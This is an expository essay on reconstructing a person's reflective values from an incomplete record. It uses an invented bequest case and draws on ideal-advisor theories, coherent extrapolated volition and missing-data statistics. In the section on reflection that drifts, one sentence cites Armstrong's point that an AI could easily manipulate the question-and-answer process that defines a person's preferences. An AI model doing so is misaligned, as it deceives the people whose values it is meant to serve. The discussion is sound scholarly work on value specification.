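# Reconstructing a Person's Reflective Values from an Incomplete Record

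## Values defined by reflection, and the part a record plays

Several theories in moral philosophy, and some proposals for guiding advanced AI systems, define a person's values as what that person would want after thinking well, with better information, more time and a clearer view of themselves. By this definition, people can be wrong about their own values. They usually cannot report them either, because almost nobody has done the thinking this requires. Anyone using the definition must therefore infer a person's values from their *record*, which is all the available evidence of those values, including choices, statements, writings, measurements and perhaps even brain data.

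In an invented case, Ana has died without a will, leaving thirty years of letters, her bank statements and some notes of how she voted. Setting aside inheritance law, which would settle the matter by rule, her executor must decide whether she would, on reflection, have wanted her savings to go to her family or to an animal charity. In one letter, Ana promises that the family will never have to worry about money. Other letters describe her distress at how farms treat animals, and her notes show two votes for stricter rules on farming. She paid the charity monthly for nine years, then cancelled the payment two years before her death. The bank statements don't show why. She may have lost faith in the charity, run short of money, or meant to set the payment up again and forgotten.

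### Why present wants are not enough

If the executor does the last thing Ana said she wanted, the result may differ from what she would have asked for had she known more. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of mathematics and AI alignment, introduces this idea with an everyday example. A friend asks for orange juice, but the refrigerator holds only lemonade. Most people bring the lemonade. The helper imagines what the friend would ask for after seeing inside the refrigerator, and does that.

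People can want something because they haven't thought it through, as well as because they lack knowledge. Someone set on revenge might give it up after a long talk about what revenge does to a civilization over time. People can also misunderstand their own motives. A man who campaigns to outlaw green shoes, sincerely believing he means well, might change his mind if a printout of his emotions showed him that he was bitter towards the people who wear them. Arbital therefore lists three ways to improve a person's thinking: more knowledge, more arguments considered, and more insight into oneself, with some added self-control.

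*Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (Muehlhauser and Helm, 2012) collects evidence that poor self-knowledge is common, which matters most to anyone who works from letters. In one experiment, researchers showed men photographs of two women's faces for a few seconds and asked which face they found more attractive. The researchers then handed each man a photograph and asked why he had chosen it, but sometimes they had secretly swapped in the other one. Very few of the men noticed, and the rest explained why they preferred the face they had just rejected. Some praised a smile when the woman they had actually picked looked solemn. A quick choice between strangers' faces is very different from a bequest, and the men may have had real preferences. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a sincere explanation gives the real motive for a choice, and Ana may be mistaken about why she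 gave to the charity even if her account is honest.

People also have wants about their wants. In an example from Muehlhauser and Helm, Mary wants cake and wishes she did not. A rule that simply satisfies present wants gives no obvious way to choose between the two.

### Ideal observers and ideal advisors

Philosophers had worked out definitions by reflection decades before anyone proposed them for machines. *Ideal-observer theories* tie moral judgments to the reactions of an imaginary judge. In Roderick Firth's 1952 version, according to a summary hosted by the Swiss university EPFL, the judge knows every non-moral fact, can perceive or imagine all of those facts, has no stake in the matter, feels no passion about it, is consistent, and is otherwise normal. Wikipedia's *Ideal observer theory* explains that Firth left out moral facts because the definition would be circular if the observer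 already knew what was right. In Richard Brandt's version, which Wikipedia quotes, "x is better than y" means that anyone fully informed about both, vividly imaginative, impartial, calm and otherwise normal would prefer x.

Such an observer is nobody in particular. It could tell the executor where the money ought to go, and Ana's papers would count only as some of the facts of the case. *Ideal-advisor theories* replace the observer with an improved version of the very person whose good is at issue, and this makes the person's record indispensable. Brandt developed an account of "rational desire" in 1979, and Peter Railton, who acknowledges a debt to it in his essay *Moral Realism* (1986), gives the construction in steps:

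1. Start with an actual person, A.
2. Give A unlimited powers of thought and imagination, and full knowledge of A's own body, mind, history and circumstances and of the laws that govern them. The result is A+.
3. Ask what A+ would want A to want, if A+ were to find himself in A's actual situation.

The last step asks what A+ would want A to want, because what A+ wants for himself is a poor guide to what is good for A. A+ has no use for further information, since he has all there is, but A might badly need some. Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and homesick and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie is dehydrated, which he cannot tell from how he feels, and milk would make him worse. Lonnie-Plus knows this and would want Lonnie to want clear fluids. On Railton's account, something is good for a person, in a non-moral sense, if it would satisfy an interest of this kind.

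Michael Smith extended the approach from a person's good to moral rightness. In *The Moral Problem* (1994), as summarised by Copp (1997) in *Belief, reason, and motivation*, what is right is what we would want ourselves to do if we were fully rational. Smith added that claims about reasons are true only if the desires of fully rational creatures would converge, and that we may have some confidence that they will. Sobel (1999), in *Do the desires of rational agents converge?*, argues that Smith justifies neither claim. The dispute affects how much the executor needs a record of Ana in particular. If all fully rational people would agree about a case like hers, the executor could learn much of her answer from anyone who reasoned well enough. Otherwise, the executor could learn it only from facts about Ana. In *Rethinking The Moral Problem*, Smith (2024) now holds that *The Moral Problem* was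 wrong about how reasoning can criticise a desire for something for its own sake.

Joe Carlsmith's essay *On the limits of idealized values* gives the general form of the view. Something is valuable relative to a person if, and because, the person would take certain attitudes towards it after "some sort of idealization procedure". A *reflection procedure* makes this concrete by specifying the conditions under which a person, or a model of them, thinks further before giving an answer. The *reflective verdict* is what the person would endorse at the end of the procedure. Philosophers dispute whether any such procedure deserves the authority that these theories give it.

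### Coherent extrapolated volition

The best-known version written for machines comes from Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), an essay about what goal to give a superintelligent AI. It begins with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, although the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky calls Fred's choice of box A his *decision*, and says that Fred's *volition* is for box B because he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was.

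Yudkowsky then considers a harder case, in which Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of artificial intelligence and someone wants his volition on how to program one. Fred would need years of education before he could answer. Different educations would produce different answers, and today's Fred might not recognise the person he had become. Yet today's Fred already has wishes that apply, since he would not want a machine to turn the solar system into paperclips.

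Yudkowsky defines the goal for humanity as what people would want if they had more knowledge, could think faster, "were more the people we wished we were" and had done more of their growing up together.

- Knowing more covers Fred and the boxes.
- Thinking faster covers the person who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate rig of ropes and sticks, and who would find a much simpler way with another week's thought.
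- Being more the people we wished we were covers a Fred who means to kill a man named Steve. Fred says that Steve hurts others. A look inside his mind shows that he hates Steve and has made up the rest, that he believes hatred never justifies killing, and that with less hatred he would be horrified at his plan. Yudkowsky leaves the murder out of Fred's volition.
- Growing up together means that the prediction should include people's influence on one another. It should not describe what each would become alone in a padded cell.

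The remaining phrases set conditions on the result. The machine should act where the prediction "converges rather than diverges" and where people's wishes "cohere rather than interfere", and people's own wishes should govern both how it extrapolates and how it interprets the result. Coherence between people matters only for a group, so three rough measures that Yudkowsky offers are more useful for one person. *Spread* is how unpredictable the verdict is. *Muddle* is self-contradiction, as with someone who would complain whether or not they got the banana. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the verdict to the person as they are now, and it ranges from verdicts they would readily accept to ones they would find incomprehensible. If spread and muddle are too great, Yudkowsky wants the machine to stop or call a programmer instead of guessing.

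Muehlhauser and Helm group the proposal with the theories of Brandt, Railton and Smith. They call the method these share *value extrapolation*, which means using someone's current values, beliefs and ways of thinking to infer what their values would be under better conditions.

### From record to verdict

As Yudkowsky remarks, a person's volition can't be observed directly. A machine would have to start from knowledge about the person, which might be a complete readout of the brain or only an approximate model of the mind. It would then apply a process he calls the *dynamic* to produce a "construal" of what the person wants. The dynamic involves building a *reconstruction*, which is a model of the person or of their values, and putting that model through a reflection procedure. These two steps are worth distinguishing because either can go wrong without the other.

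| Part of the chain | Fred and the boxes | Ana's savings |
|---|---|---|
| Record | His request for box A, and his known wish for a diamond | Letters, bank statements, notes of votes |
| Reconstruction | A man who takes whichever box he thinks holds the diamond | A model of what Ana believed, what she cared about and how she decided |
| Reflection procedure | Tell him where the diamond is | Still to choose: perhaps a calm month with accurate accounts of the family's needs and the charity's work |
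| Reflective verdict | Box B | Family, charity, a division between them, or no settled answer |

Fred and Lonnie are easy cases because each has a clear final aim (a diamond for Fred, an end to feeling ill for Lonnie) and is mistaken only about the means. Almost any dehydrated traveller who wanted to feel better would, once informed, want clear fluids, so the advisor hardly needs Lonnie's personal history. Ana's case is harder because she cared about both her family and the charity, which now compete for the same money. Full information about them might still not settle how she would weigh one against the other, and for that the executor has to rely on the record.

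Ana's death also removes a safeguard, because she can no longer hear an argument and reject it. Yudkowsky thinks that a person helping a friend should not extrapolate past the point where the friend would readily agree. If the friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, the helper should accept that.

### Two meanings of "fix"

To claim that Ana's record fixes her values is to claim one of two quite different things.

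The claim may be that the record is good enough *evidence*. Ana's reflective verdict is then a fact about Ana, and the papers help the executor find it. Railton holds that Lonnie has an interest in clear fluids because of his constitution and circumstances. The wants of Lonnie-Plus follow from those facts and do not create them. Railton compares this to a physicist estimating the chance that a uranium sample will decay at a certain rate. An ideally informed physicist would name the right figure, but the chance does not depend on the physicist. Arbital similarly holds that what is right, for a given person at a given moment, is a fixed answer that the person can be unsure of and cannot change by taking a pill that alters their opinions. An AI that ran an approximate extrapolation on a good model of the person's actual mind would learn something true about that answer.

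On this reading, a *distortion* is any gap between the verdict a reconstruction gives and the verdict the person would give under the same reflection procedure. It is a mistake even if nobody discovers it. Suppose Ana put cash in an animal shelter's collection tin every week, and no document mentions it. An executor who decides in favor of her family because her bank payments to the shelter stopped may have got Ana wrong.

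However, we can be wrong about what A+ would want only if there is a fact about it. Railton allows that A+ might find several sets of wants equally good, and regards this as harmless. He is less sure that the description of A+ is definite enough to yield answers at all. He gives two reasons for hope: small changes of belief have fairly predictable effects on desire, so a long series of them might lead to A+, and as people's beliefs become more alike, their desires tend to as well. He says each suggestion depends on a "big if". The first works only if the order of the changes makes no difference to the result, and the second helps only if the description of A+ settles everything that A+ believes.

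The other claim is that the record fixes Ana's values *by definition*, so that her values are whatever the model built from these documents would endorse after reflection. The cash in the tin is then no longer missing evidence, because the definition depends only on the documents. Any error in building the model becomes part of what her values are said to be.

A machine needs a person's values defined as a question it can compute. In Arbital's *Indirect decision theory*, Paul Christiano defines the utility of a possible world as how good he would judge it to be after an idealized process of reflection. His definition uses the word "I", which a programmer has to replace with something specific. If "I" refers to the living man, the machine can be uncertain about his judgment and look for better evidence. If it refers to a model specified from recorded data, as in another construction Christiano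 has proposed, the definition itself depends on the record.

Yudkowsky's example shows a drawback of defining a person's volition as the output of a process. Someone could give the name "volition-extrapolating dynamic" to a process that replaces Fred with a potted plant and decodes the waving of its leaves. If Fred's volition is a fact about Fred, the process gets it wrong. If his volition is defined as the output of the process, that output cannot be wrong, and a critic can object only that the definition is a bad one. The definitional reading therefore moves the error from the estimate, where new evidence might correct it, to the choice of definition, where new evidence about Fred has no bearing.

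Yudkowsky's own proposal leans towards evidence. He wants to set up the question so that approximating the answer is a matter of "simple fact". But he lets the first extrapolation rewrite the method for the next, and he concedes that different acceptable starting definitions might settle into different final ones. At that point the designer's choices have helped to make the answer. Ana's executor faces the same difficulty on a small scale, and several questions have to be answered before the money can go anywhere:

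- Which reflection counts? A weekend with the accounts and ten years of moral philosophy might leave Ana in different places.
- What do the papers leave out, and what may the executor assume in its place?
- Many models of Ana fit the same papers. What singles one out?
- Did the cancelled payment express what she wanted, or was it a slip?
- How well do reconstructions do when the person is alive to check them?
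- Would a model that predicts Ana's ordinary answers also change its mind where she would have changed hers?
- How much distortion can the decision bear? Muehlhauser and Helm leave a general form of this question open when they ask how resilient human values are to imperfect extrapolation.
- When the executor finally writes down "family" or "charity", how much of that answer came from Ana's papers, and how much from the executor?

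## Choosing the reflection whose verdict counts

Suppose Ana's executor builds a model of her, gives it a simulated weekend to consider accurate accounts of the family's needs and the charity's work, and gets the answer "family". An old friend objects that ten years of moral philosophy would have persuaded her to choose the charity. Both may be right, because the living Ana might have said "family" after a weekend of reflection but "charity" after ten years of philosophy.

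The model's accuracy therefore depends on which reflection it has to reproduce. A distortion is a difference between the model's verdict and Ana's under the same procedure, so it can't be measured until someone specifies that procedure. If the model's verdict after a weekend of reflection were compared with Ana's after a decade, the difference would combine the model's errors with the effect of the extra time.

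### What a procedure has to specify

A usable procedure settles at least five things, and each of them could change Ana's answer.

| Setting | Some of the options for Ana |
|---|---|
| Information | Corrections to her false beliefs; the full accounts; everything there is to know about both bequests |
| Time | A weekend, a month, ten years |
| Company | Nobody; her family; a charity worker who argues well |
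| Permitted changes to her | Rest and calm; less resentment of a brother; a far larger memory |
| Stopping point | A fixed date; the day she stops changing her mind; the point where her present self could no longer follow the reasoning |

Philosophers who agree that informed desires matter still disagree about what being informed requires. Sobel's *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009) notes that Bernard Williams required only that the person have no false beliefs, while David Lewis required perfectly accurate imagination but not knowledge of every fact. Under Williams's standard, Ana would lose any false belief that the charity had wasted her money. Under Lewis's, she would also picture the inside of a crowded chicken shed as vividly as her niece's kitchen, which might move her even if none of her beliefs was false.

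It is harder to decide which changes the reflection should permit. Most people see nothing wrong with a pleasant ten-minute chat between people who disagree, but most object to brainwashing. In *New circumstances, new values?*, the AI researcher Stuart Armstrong (2017) asks what follows if the two turn out to be the same thing, as they might with a persuasive enough speaker. In a subtler example from Carlsmith, a novel with no falsehoods or bad logic regularly turns its readers into egoists, and an altruist learns that it would do the same to him. Should his reflection include reading the novel, if it looks like a trap to him beforehand but he would call it a revelation afterwards?

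One test, which Carlsmith credits to a discussion with Carl Shulman, treats a change as suspect if the same method could have persuaded the person of anything. This test would flag the attachment people form to whichever home town they have, though few would call that brainwashing. It would also miss a message that could overpower someone because of its particular content. Loeb (1995) rejects full-information theories altogether for a related reason. They treat information as a cause of new desires, and he argues that this loses the idea that made the theories attractive, that informed desires are *better*.

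In 2005, David Enoch doubted that anything favors one procedure over another, apart from the answer it gives. Sobel sets out his argument and tries to answer it. People change the battery in a watch so that it shows the correct time, which doesn't depend on the watch. If the watch's reading *made* it noon, a flat battery would be no defect. Similarly, if Ana's desires make things good for her, Enoch sees no reason to improve the conditions in which she forms them.

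Sobel replies that a desire formed in ignorance is, in a sense, a desire for something else, the option as the person falsely imagines it. He compares idealization to a careful test of which ice cream someone likes best. The tester has the person rinse between flavors, keeps them equally hungry and varies the order, without any view about which flavor should win. This constrains the executor, whose procedure should include whatever gives Ana a truer picture of what each bequest would do and leave out flattery, exhaustion and drugs. But it doesn't give her a way to weigh the two bequests once she sees both clearly. Carlsmith thinks that idealization consists mostly of this weighing, and that the facts don't even explain why a person should decide when calm rather than when passionate.

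### Two orders, two verdicts

Suppose the executor has nevertheless settled all five. Ana gets a calm month alone with accurate accounts and two essays, and nobody tampers with her. The reflection ends when she has read both essays and thought them over. Essay A argues that suffering matters equally no matter who experiences it, so money should go where it prevents the most. Essay B argues that a promise gives the people who relied on it a claim, and that the promiser can't cancel that claim just because she has found a better use for the money.

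| Order | After the first essay | After the second | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, then B | She comes to see her loyalty to the family as favoritism | She reads B as an excuse for that favoritism | Charity |
| B, then A | She comes to see her promise as a debt | She takes A as a guide to spending what is left once she has paid her debts, and this debt takes all of it | Family |

Both versions of Ana start in the same state of mind and read the same two essays, but they read them in opposite orders and end in different states. The order matters because the first essay changes what she will accept as a good reason when she reads the second. It wouldn't matter to someone who treated the essays purely as evidence about some independent fact, with fixed views about how strongly each bore on it, because updating by the rules of probability doesn't depend on the order of the evidence.

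Carlsmith thinks much of ordinary life works like this. For example, someone might meet Suzy, who loves the Stoics, move to Delaware with her, read Seneca, and end up with values that a different meeting would never have produced. Ten essays could be read in 3,628,800 different orders. Many of those orders might lead to the same verdict, but the executor can't assume that they do.

Suppose the executor has a complete record, including a perfect scan of Ana's brain, and enough computing power to run both versions of the month. Both predictions are then exactly right, with zero distortion. Ana would choose the charity if she read A first and the family if she read B first, and no further fact of this kind determines which order counts. The executor might discover that a friend had already posted essay A to Ana when she died, so that she would probably have read it first. But her values would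 then depend on whether the post was delayed, and it's hard to see why they should. Picking the order at random gives the two choices even odds, but someone still has to decide what bequest to make given those odds.

Cases like this defeat Railton's hope of reaching the fully informed self by small steps, which he made conditional on the order not mattering.

### Whether one advisor can take in every life

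An ice-cream tester treats the order of tasting as interference and tries to remove its effect. The equivalent for Ana would be a single advisor who has taken in everything and compares the options from no particular starting point. Rosati (1995) describes the appeal of such an advisor, who seems to supply a standard for comparing lives that otherwise have no common measure, even if no real person could apply it. But she argued that the idea of such an advisor makes no sense, as did Sobel (1994).

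Gwern's *Against utilitarianism* reconstructs Sobel's argument and collects published replies to it. The main steps are these:

1. *Nobody can judge certain lives without living them.* Anton Tupa denies this in a 2006 thesis. He thinks an advisor could know enough about a life from a description, without taking up the point of view of the person who lives it.
2. *Living one life can make it impossible to experience another properly.* Sobel's example is a first kiss. An advisor who has had many kisses can no longer find out what one would be like for a person who has never kissed anyone. Gerald Beaulieu, replying to Rosati, argues that an advisor with enough memory could appreciate points of view that differ from each other.
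3. *Forgetting doesn't solve the problem.* The advisor could live each life, forget it, live the next, and recover all the memories at the end. But whoever recovers them has a different outlook from the people who lived those lives, and might misjudge them or go mad. Stephen Campbell would have the advisor compare lives two at a time and accept a ranking that is accurate without being perfectly precise.
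4. *The advisor's outlook changes over time, so there are really many advisors.* They may disagree, and choosing the one who exists at a particular moment looks arbitrary. The different versions could instead vote and bargain in a parliament, an arrangement inspired by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Somebody then has to justify the voting rules.

Rosati's version concerns the advisor's character. Norlin (1995), reviewing her paper, explains that choosing licorice over peach ice cream doesn't turn anyone into a different person, but choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of resolute obtuseness does, because a person who takes up one cultivates sensibilities that the other would stifle. An advisor who could fully appreciate both lives would have to be so changeable that she had no settled personality from which to prefer either. Murphy (1999) quotes a related point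 from Sobel, that the limits the theory removes "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value".

Critics disagree about how much this damages full-information accounts. Norlin thinks Rosati shows only that a fully informed advisor is very hard to imagine. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, accepts the argument against the usual versions of these accounts. Gwern disputes the assumption in Sobel's argument that the advisor must never err. Without that assumption, an advisor with patchy knowledge or slightly inconsistent judgments would be good enough.

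Because a flawed advisor can still point in the right direction, that last reply helps an executor who treats the advisor's verdict as evidence of Ana's values, but not one who defines her values as whatever the advisor endorses.

Norlin also notes that the objections apply to an advisor who knows everything about the options, but not to an account that asks only for what the person is capable of knowing. Ana needs less information than most people because the bequest takes effect after her death and she will live neither future. An accurate picture of two uses of her money may be enough. Sobel himself still considers informed-desire accounts the most plausible theories of well-being available. But someone has to set the limit on information, and Loeb warns that limiting it to the science of a person's own day would make what is good for her depend implausibly on when she lived. Limiting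 information also doesn't remove the problem of order, which Ana met with only two essays.

Rosati also questions whether an idealized self has authority over the actual person. A person without empathy may not be moved to learn that an empathetic version of herself would want her to be kinder, just as someone who hates chocolate need not order chocolate pie because an imaginary chocolate-lover would. Rosati adds that the theory identifies people with their current motives, and so can't properly address what kind of person to be. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, answers that people's ideals for themselves can be among their motives. If so, the executor might be able to use Ana's own ideals to work out which reflection she would respect.

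### Why the person's own preferences don't settle it

Carlsmith examines that possibility and the alternatives, and finds problems with all of them. He starts with an imaginary robot that has "maximize paperclips" written in a slot in its program. Engineers could make the robot much smarter and check that the slot still held the same words. Humans have no such slot, and on the view Carlsmith is examining, a person's values are whatever the reflection produces, so nobody can pick the right procedure by requiring that it leave the values unchanged.

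Suppose, then, that Ana's present attitudes determine how she should reflect. She may be as torn about how to reflect as she is about the money. Carlsmith compares this to telling a group that can't agree on a voting rule to settle the matter by using the best voting rule. It is also unclear why a wish about how to think should take priority over a wish about animals, when both are wishes. If her present preference determines the right procedure, she can't be wrong about it, but people plainly can be, since some would choose a way of reflecting that locked in their ignorance early on.

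Letting a wiser Ana choose is circular, because someone must first say what makes her wiser. Her approval after the fact proves little, since a person brainwashed into maximizing paperclips could sincerely endorse the brainwashing as the moment she learned what matters. Adding more checks doesn't solve the problem either. If ten copies of Ana think for a thousand years and ten more review every step, someone can still ask why ten were used rather than a hundred.

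Going in small steps partly solves this problem. Ana as she is now approves a first modest improvement, such as a night's sleep and the correct accounts. The rested, better-informed Ana then approves the next. This works well while the faults are obvious. But later steps require judgments about which of her conflicting concerns should get more weight, and the order of those steps can matter as much as the order of the essays. Carlsmith allows that many different procedures might still converge on roughly the same values, but he offers this as a hope, without evidence.

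Carlsmith's remaining worry is that the theory makes people too passive. If Ana were fully informed, with both files open, a rule to do whatever she would do with full information wouldn't help her decide, because she would have that information and still be undecided. At some point she would have to choose, and Carlsmith thinks such a choice creates a standard where there was none to discover. When a friend worried that his own ideal self might turn out like Voldemort, Carlsmith's view was that the friend could simply refuse to take that self as an authority.

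He admits that he has no worked-out account of what keeps such choices from being arbitrary, and that theories based on desires may avoid the loop because desires arise without anyone deciding to have them. Still, the worry is serious for anyone working from a record. If Ana's values in this matter depended on a choice she never made, a model that makes the choice now isn't recovering her values.

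### Reflection that drifts away from the person

A procedure can also give one definite answer that the starting person would find appalling. In *Values determined by "stopping" properties*, Armstrong imagines "Mahatma Armstrong", a somewhat altruistic being who makes a series of perfectly rational self-improvements and ends up destroying all life. This can happen because each version approves of the next, and approval of each step doesn't add up to approval of the whole series. Today's Ana may trust next month's Ana, who trusts the Ana of the month after, without trusting the Ana of the year 3000.

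Armstrong objects that procedures like this are defined by where they stop. Many final states meet the condition that "she no longer wants to change", including some that have nothing to do with Ana. He adds that an AI could easily manipulate the question-and-answer process that many proposals use to define a person's preferences.

One defense of a verdict that the person rejects today is that people often reject good verdicts at first. In Arbital's example, the man set on revenge would probably have scoffed if told that he would give it up. A procedure that throws out every verdict the person dislikes today can correct only the mistakes that the person is already willing to admit. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a galaxy-sized brain, who wants to fill the world with patterns of light among tiny mirrors and can't explain why in terms that the ordinary Carlsmith would understand.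 That version might have discovered something precious or gone badly wrong, and Carlsmith doubts that there is always a fact about which.

Armstrong has since moved away from trying to find someone's true idealized values. He says he wants to get an AI to construct values that reasonably extend human ones. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), a podcast interview, he says that some extensions are trivial, such as recognizing a car in a slightly different color. When the basic categories for describing the world have changed, however, he says it is "really not clear what to do".

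Ana's papers would support both kinds of extension. If the charity had merged with another and changed its name, anyone reading her letters would extend her concern to its successor. It is harder to extend anything in the letters to a conflict between the charity and her family. The executor's argument for extending her values to that conflict depends on the word "reasonable", and the executor decides what that word covers.

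### Acting when the answers differ

The most cautious response is to keep only what every acceptable procedure agrees on. One bequest then ranks above another only if it does so under all of them. This rule still settles some cases. Carlsmith doubts that many of his possible ideal selves would want to eat bricks or fill the universe with helium, and both versions of Ana would refuse to leave her savings to a company running the kind of farm she hated. For the remaining cases, a commenter on Gwern's post concludes that if some informed versions of a person recommend one life and others another, the two lives are incomparable, much as some heads are neither clearly bald nor clearly not.

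Requiring all acceptable procedures to agree gives the executor no answer exactly where one is needed. The result also depends on which procedures count as acceptable, since admitting one eccentric procedure can destroy any agreement. A majority rule would be less strict, but it requires a way of counting procedures. Counting three million orderings of the same essays separately would give a very different majority from counting them as one.

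Letting the person choose the procedure fits better with the idea that these are her values. Ana might have written that she never made a large gift without sleeping on it and talking to her sister. The executor could then use Ana's method, despite Carlsmith's objections to treating it as beyond criticism. But the executor would be inferring that preference from the same incomplete papers, and Ana may not have trusted a habit that suited a monthly donation with everything she owned.

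Limiting how far reflection may go guards against drift. Yudkowsky's rule for helping a friend is to stop where the friend would no longer readily agree. Under Shemmer's stricter limit, the informed self may recommend a desire only if the actual person could rationally adopt it on learning of the recommendation. This requires a justification that she, or someone she had good reason to trust, could in principle follow. In his example, an informed self has undergone a religious conversion that the information permitted but did not require. That self should not recommend conversion to the actual person.

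Ana's two verdicts look much like that conversion. Her information allows both but demands neither, so on Shemmer's limit neither version could press her conclusion on the actual Ana, who stays undecided. Shemmer's aim is to show how much the limit excludes. Suppose someone has only ever eaten chocolate ice cream, and their informed self has tried vanilla and loves it. Unless vanilla serves an aim the person already has, the informed self can't offer the required kind of justification. Yet most people would say trying vanilla would be good for this person. Shemmer thinks this conflict counts against the full-information theory itself.

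The executor can instead accept that Ana's values support more than one answer about this choice. Carlsmith recommends a good deal of tolerance for this, since most useful words have vague edges and people manage with them. But the executor still has to decide who gets the savings. Dividing them equally seems fair to both versions of Ana, but might satisfy neither. If the family needs the whole sum to keep its home, giving them half breaks the promise and also takes money from the animals. A vote between the versions, or a coin toss, would use a rule that Ana never endorsed.

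These drawbacks differ enough that the executor has reason to use the responses in sequence. The executor can first use agreement across procedures to rule out bequests that no plausible version of Ana would make. For the remaining bequests, her letters may then show how she settled such conflicts. If she regularly paid what she owed before giving anything away, that favors reading essay B first, and the executor can defend "family" as the verdict of her own way of deciding. If the letters show no such pattern, the executor has to choose the reading order and should record that choice as an assumption, so that nobody later thinks it came from Ana's papers.

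## Finding the gaps in a record and filling them

Whichever reflection the executor chooses, the model of Ana that goes through it has to be based on her papers, which have gaps. Some of her choices aren't recorded there, like the cash she may have put in an animal shelter's tin. There are also choices she never faced. She gave away small sums for years, but nobody ever asked her to give away everything at once. Evidence of an unrecorded gift might still turn up in a niece's diary, but there can be no record of a choice she never faced, so the executor has to predict it.

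### Choices that nobody recorded

Suppose Ana put a dated tick in her diary whenever she gave money away. The diary has 100 ticks, and her bank statements name the recipients of 70 of these gifts. Family received 42 of the 70, or 60%. The recipients of the other 30 are unknown. What share of all her gifts went to family?

The answer depends on why the names are missing. In *Inference and Missing Data*, Rubin (1976) worked out when an analyst may ignore the reason. The main condition is that the data are *missing at random*, which means that, given everything on record, these gaps would have been just as likely whatever the missing values were. In *What Is Meant by "Missing at Random"?*, Seaman, Galati and colleagues (2013) note that Rubin's condition concerns only the gaps that occurred, while most later authors extend it to every pattern that could have occurred. Rubin's version suits an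 executor, who has only one set of papers. A stricter condition, *missing completely at random*, requires that the gaps be unrelated to any of the values, recorded or not.

To see how the difference affects Ana's figures, suppose all 30 unnamed gifts come from her early years. She made 50 gifts in those years, and 18 of the 20 with names went to family. She made another 50 gifts in her later years, all with names, and 24 of those went to family.

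| What the executor assumes about the 30 unnamed gifts | How many went to family | Family's share of all 100 |
|---|---|---|
| They resembled the named gifts as a whole | 18 | 60% |
| They resembled the named gifts from the same years | 27 | 69% |
| Ana gave to relatives in cash, to spare them embarrassment | 30 | 72% |
| Ana hid her gifts to charity from a disapproving brother | 0 | 42% |

The dates count against the 60% estimate, because a purely random loss would be unlikely to spare every later gift. The 69% estimate assumes that the data are missing at random. This means that the loss depends on the year, which the executor knows, but among gifts from the same year it does not depend on the recipient. If Ana gave in cash or hid her gifts, the data are missing *not* at random, because whether a gift is missing from the record depends on who received it.

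The papers give no way to choose between 69%, 72% and 42%. According to *Multiple imputation and test-wise deletion for causal discovery with incomplete cohort data* (2021), nobody can determine empirically whether the values in a dataset are missing at random. For Ana, the list of missing names would settle the question. *Graphical Models for Processing Missing Data* (2018) quotes Rubin's advice that statisticians should think far more often about the process that causes missing data.

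The economist Charles Manski begins by assuming nothing about that process. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, splits the unknown quantity into a part that the data reveal and a part that they don't. For Ana, the split is:

family's share = (share among named gifts × fraction named) + (share among unnamed gifts × fraction unnamed)

The papers supply three of these four numbers: 0.60, 0.70 and 0.30. The fourth, the share among the unnamed gifts, could be anything from 0 to 1, so the true share is between 0.60 × 0.70 = 0.42 and 0.42 + 0.30 = 0.72. The range is always as wide as the fraction of the data that is missing.

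More data of the same kind doesn't narrow the range. If Ana had made 1,000 gifts and 30% still had no name, family's share would still lie between 42% and 72%. Manski contrasts this with statistical imprecision, which comes from having a small sample and shrinks as the sample grows. Only better data can narrow Ana's range. If the niece's diary confirmed that 12 of the unnamed gifts went to the family, the range would become 54% to 72%. *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (2026) gives a similar result for averages when a value itself affects whether it goes missing. Without further information or assumptions, no valid method can produce a narrower range.

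The method also needs a limit on what the missing values could be. A share of gifts can't exceed 100%, but the average size of a gift has no upper limit, and a single unnamed gift might have been larger than all the others together. Manski shows that the data then provide no information about the average. Ana's cash withdrawals would help set a limit, because she can't have handed over more cash than she had.

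People often complain that such ranges are too wide to use. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) reports that the statistician Cochran tried them in 1953 for surveys with missing answers and gave them up for this reason. Ana's range includes 50%, so the executor can't say that most of her gifts went to family. Manski replies that a wide range accurately reflects what the data support. Adding assumptions can narrow it, but stronger assumptions make the conclusion less credible, which he calls the Law of Decreasing Credibility.

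Two assumptions about Ana show how much can depend on the choice. One concerns the reasons for the gaps. In a study of HIV in Malawi, *Using Missing Types to Improve Partial Identification* (2016) treats some gaps as unrelated to a person's HIV status, such as those due to careless data collection or to people moving away during the survey. This narrows the range without any assumption about the remaining gaps. Suppose, similarly, that the bank routinely destroyed the records of 20 of Ana's early gifts, and that she made the other 10 in cash. The bank didn't care who received the money, so the executor can assume that 90% of the 20 went to family, like the named gifts from those years. That adds 18 to the 42 already known. The cash gifts could all have gone to family or none of them could, so the range becomes 60% to 70%. (The 90% comes from only 20 gifts, so it also carries some ordinary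 statistical imprecision.)

The other assumption is that Ana divided her gifts the same way all her life. Manski illustrates this kind of reasoning with three clinicians. The data place the chance of survival between 0.4 and 0.7 for the first clinician's patients, between 0.2 and 0.6 for the second's, and between 0.5 and 1 for the third's. If the chance is the same for all three, it must lie where the ranges overlap, between 0.5 and 0.6. Family's share of Ana's early gifts lies between 36% and 96%, and its share of her later gifts is exactly 48%. If the share never changed, it was 48% throughout.

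So the same papers give at least 60% under one assumption and 48% under the other. The executor has better grounds for the assumption about the bank, because a phone call could confirm how the bank disposes of old records. The assumption of lifelong habits looks doubtful for a woman who paid a charity every month for nine years and then stopped.

### What each kind of paper leaves out

Each kind of paper in Ana's record exists for a reason of its own, and the reason affects what it omits.

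*Letters* go to people who are somewhere else. If Ana saw her sister every week, her letters may barely mention the person she cared about most. She would also have left out what her readers already knew and what would have hurt them, so her letters to her family are unlikely to show any resentment she felt toward them.

*Purchases* leave a record of the date, amount and payee, but seldom of the reason, so the executor can't tell what the cancelled payment meant. Bank statements also omit cash purchases, time Ana gave for free, things she wanted but couldn't afford, and things she decided not to buy. If she gave up meat because of how farms treat animals, the only trace might be a smaller supermarket bill.

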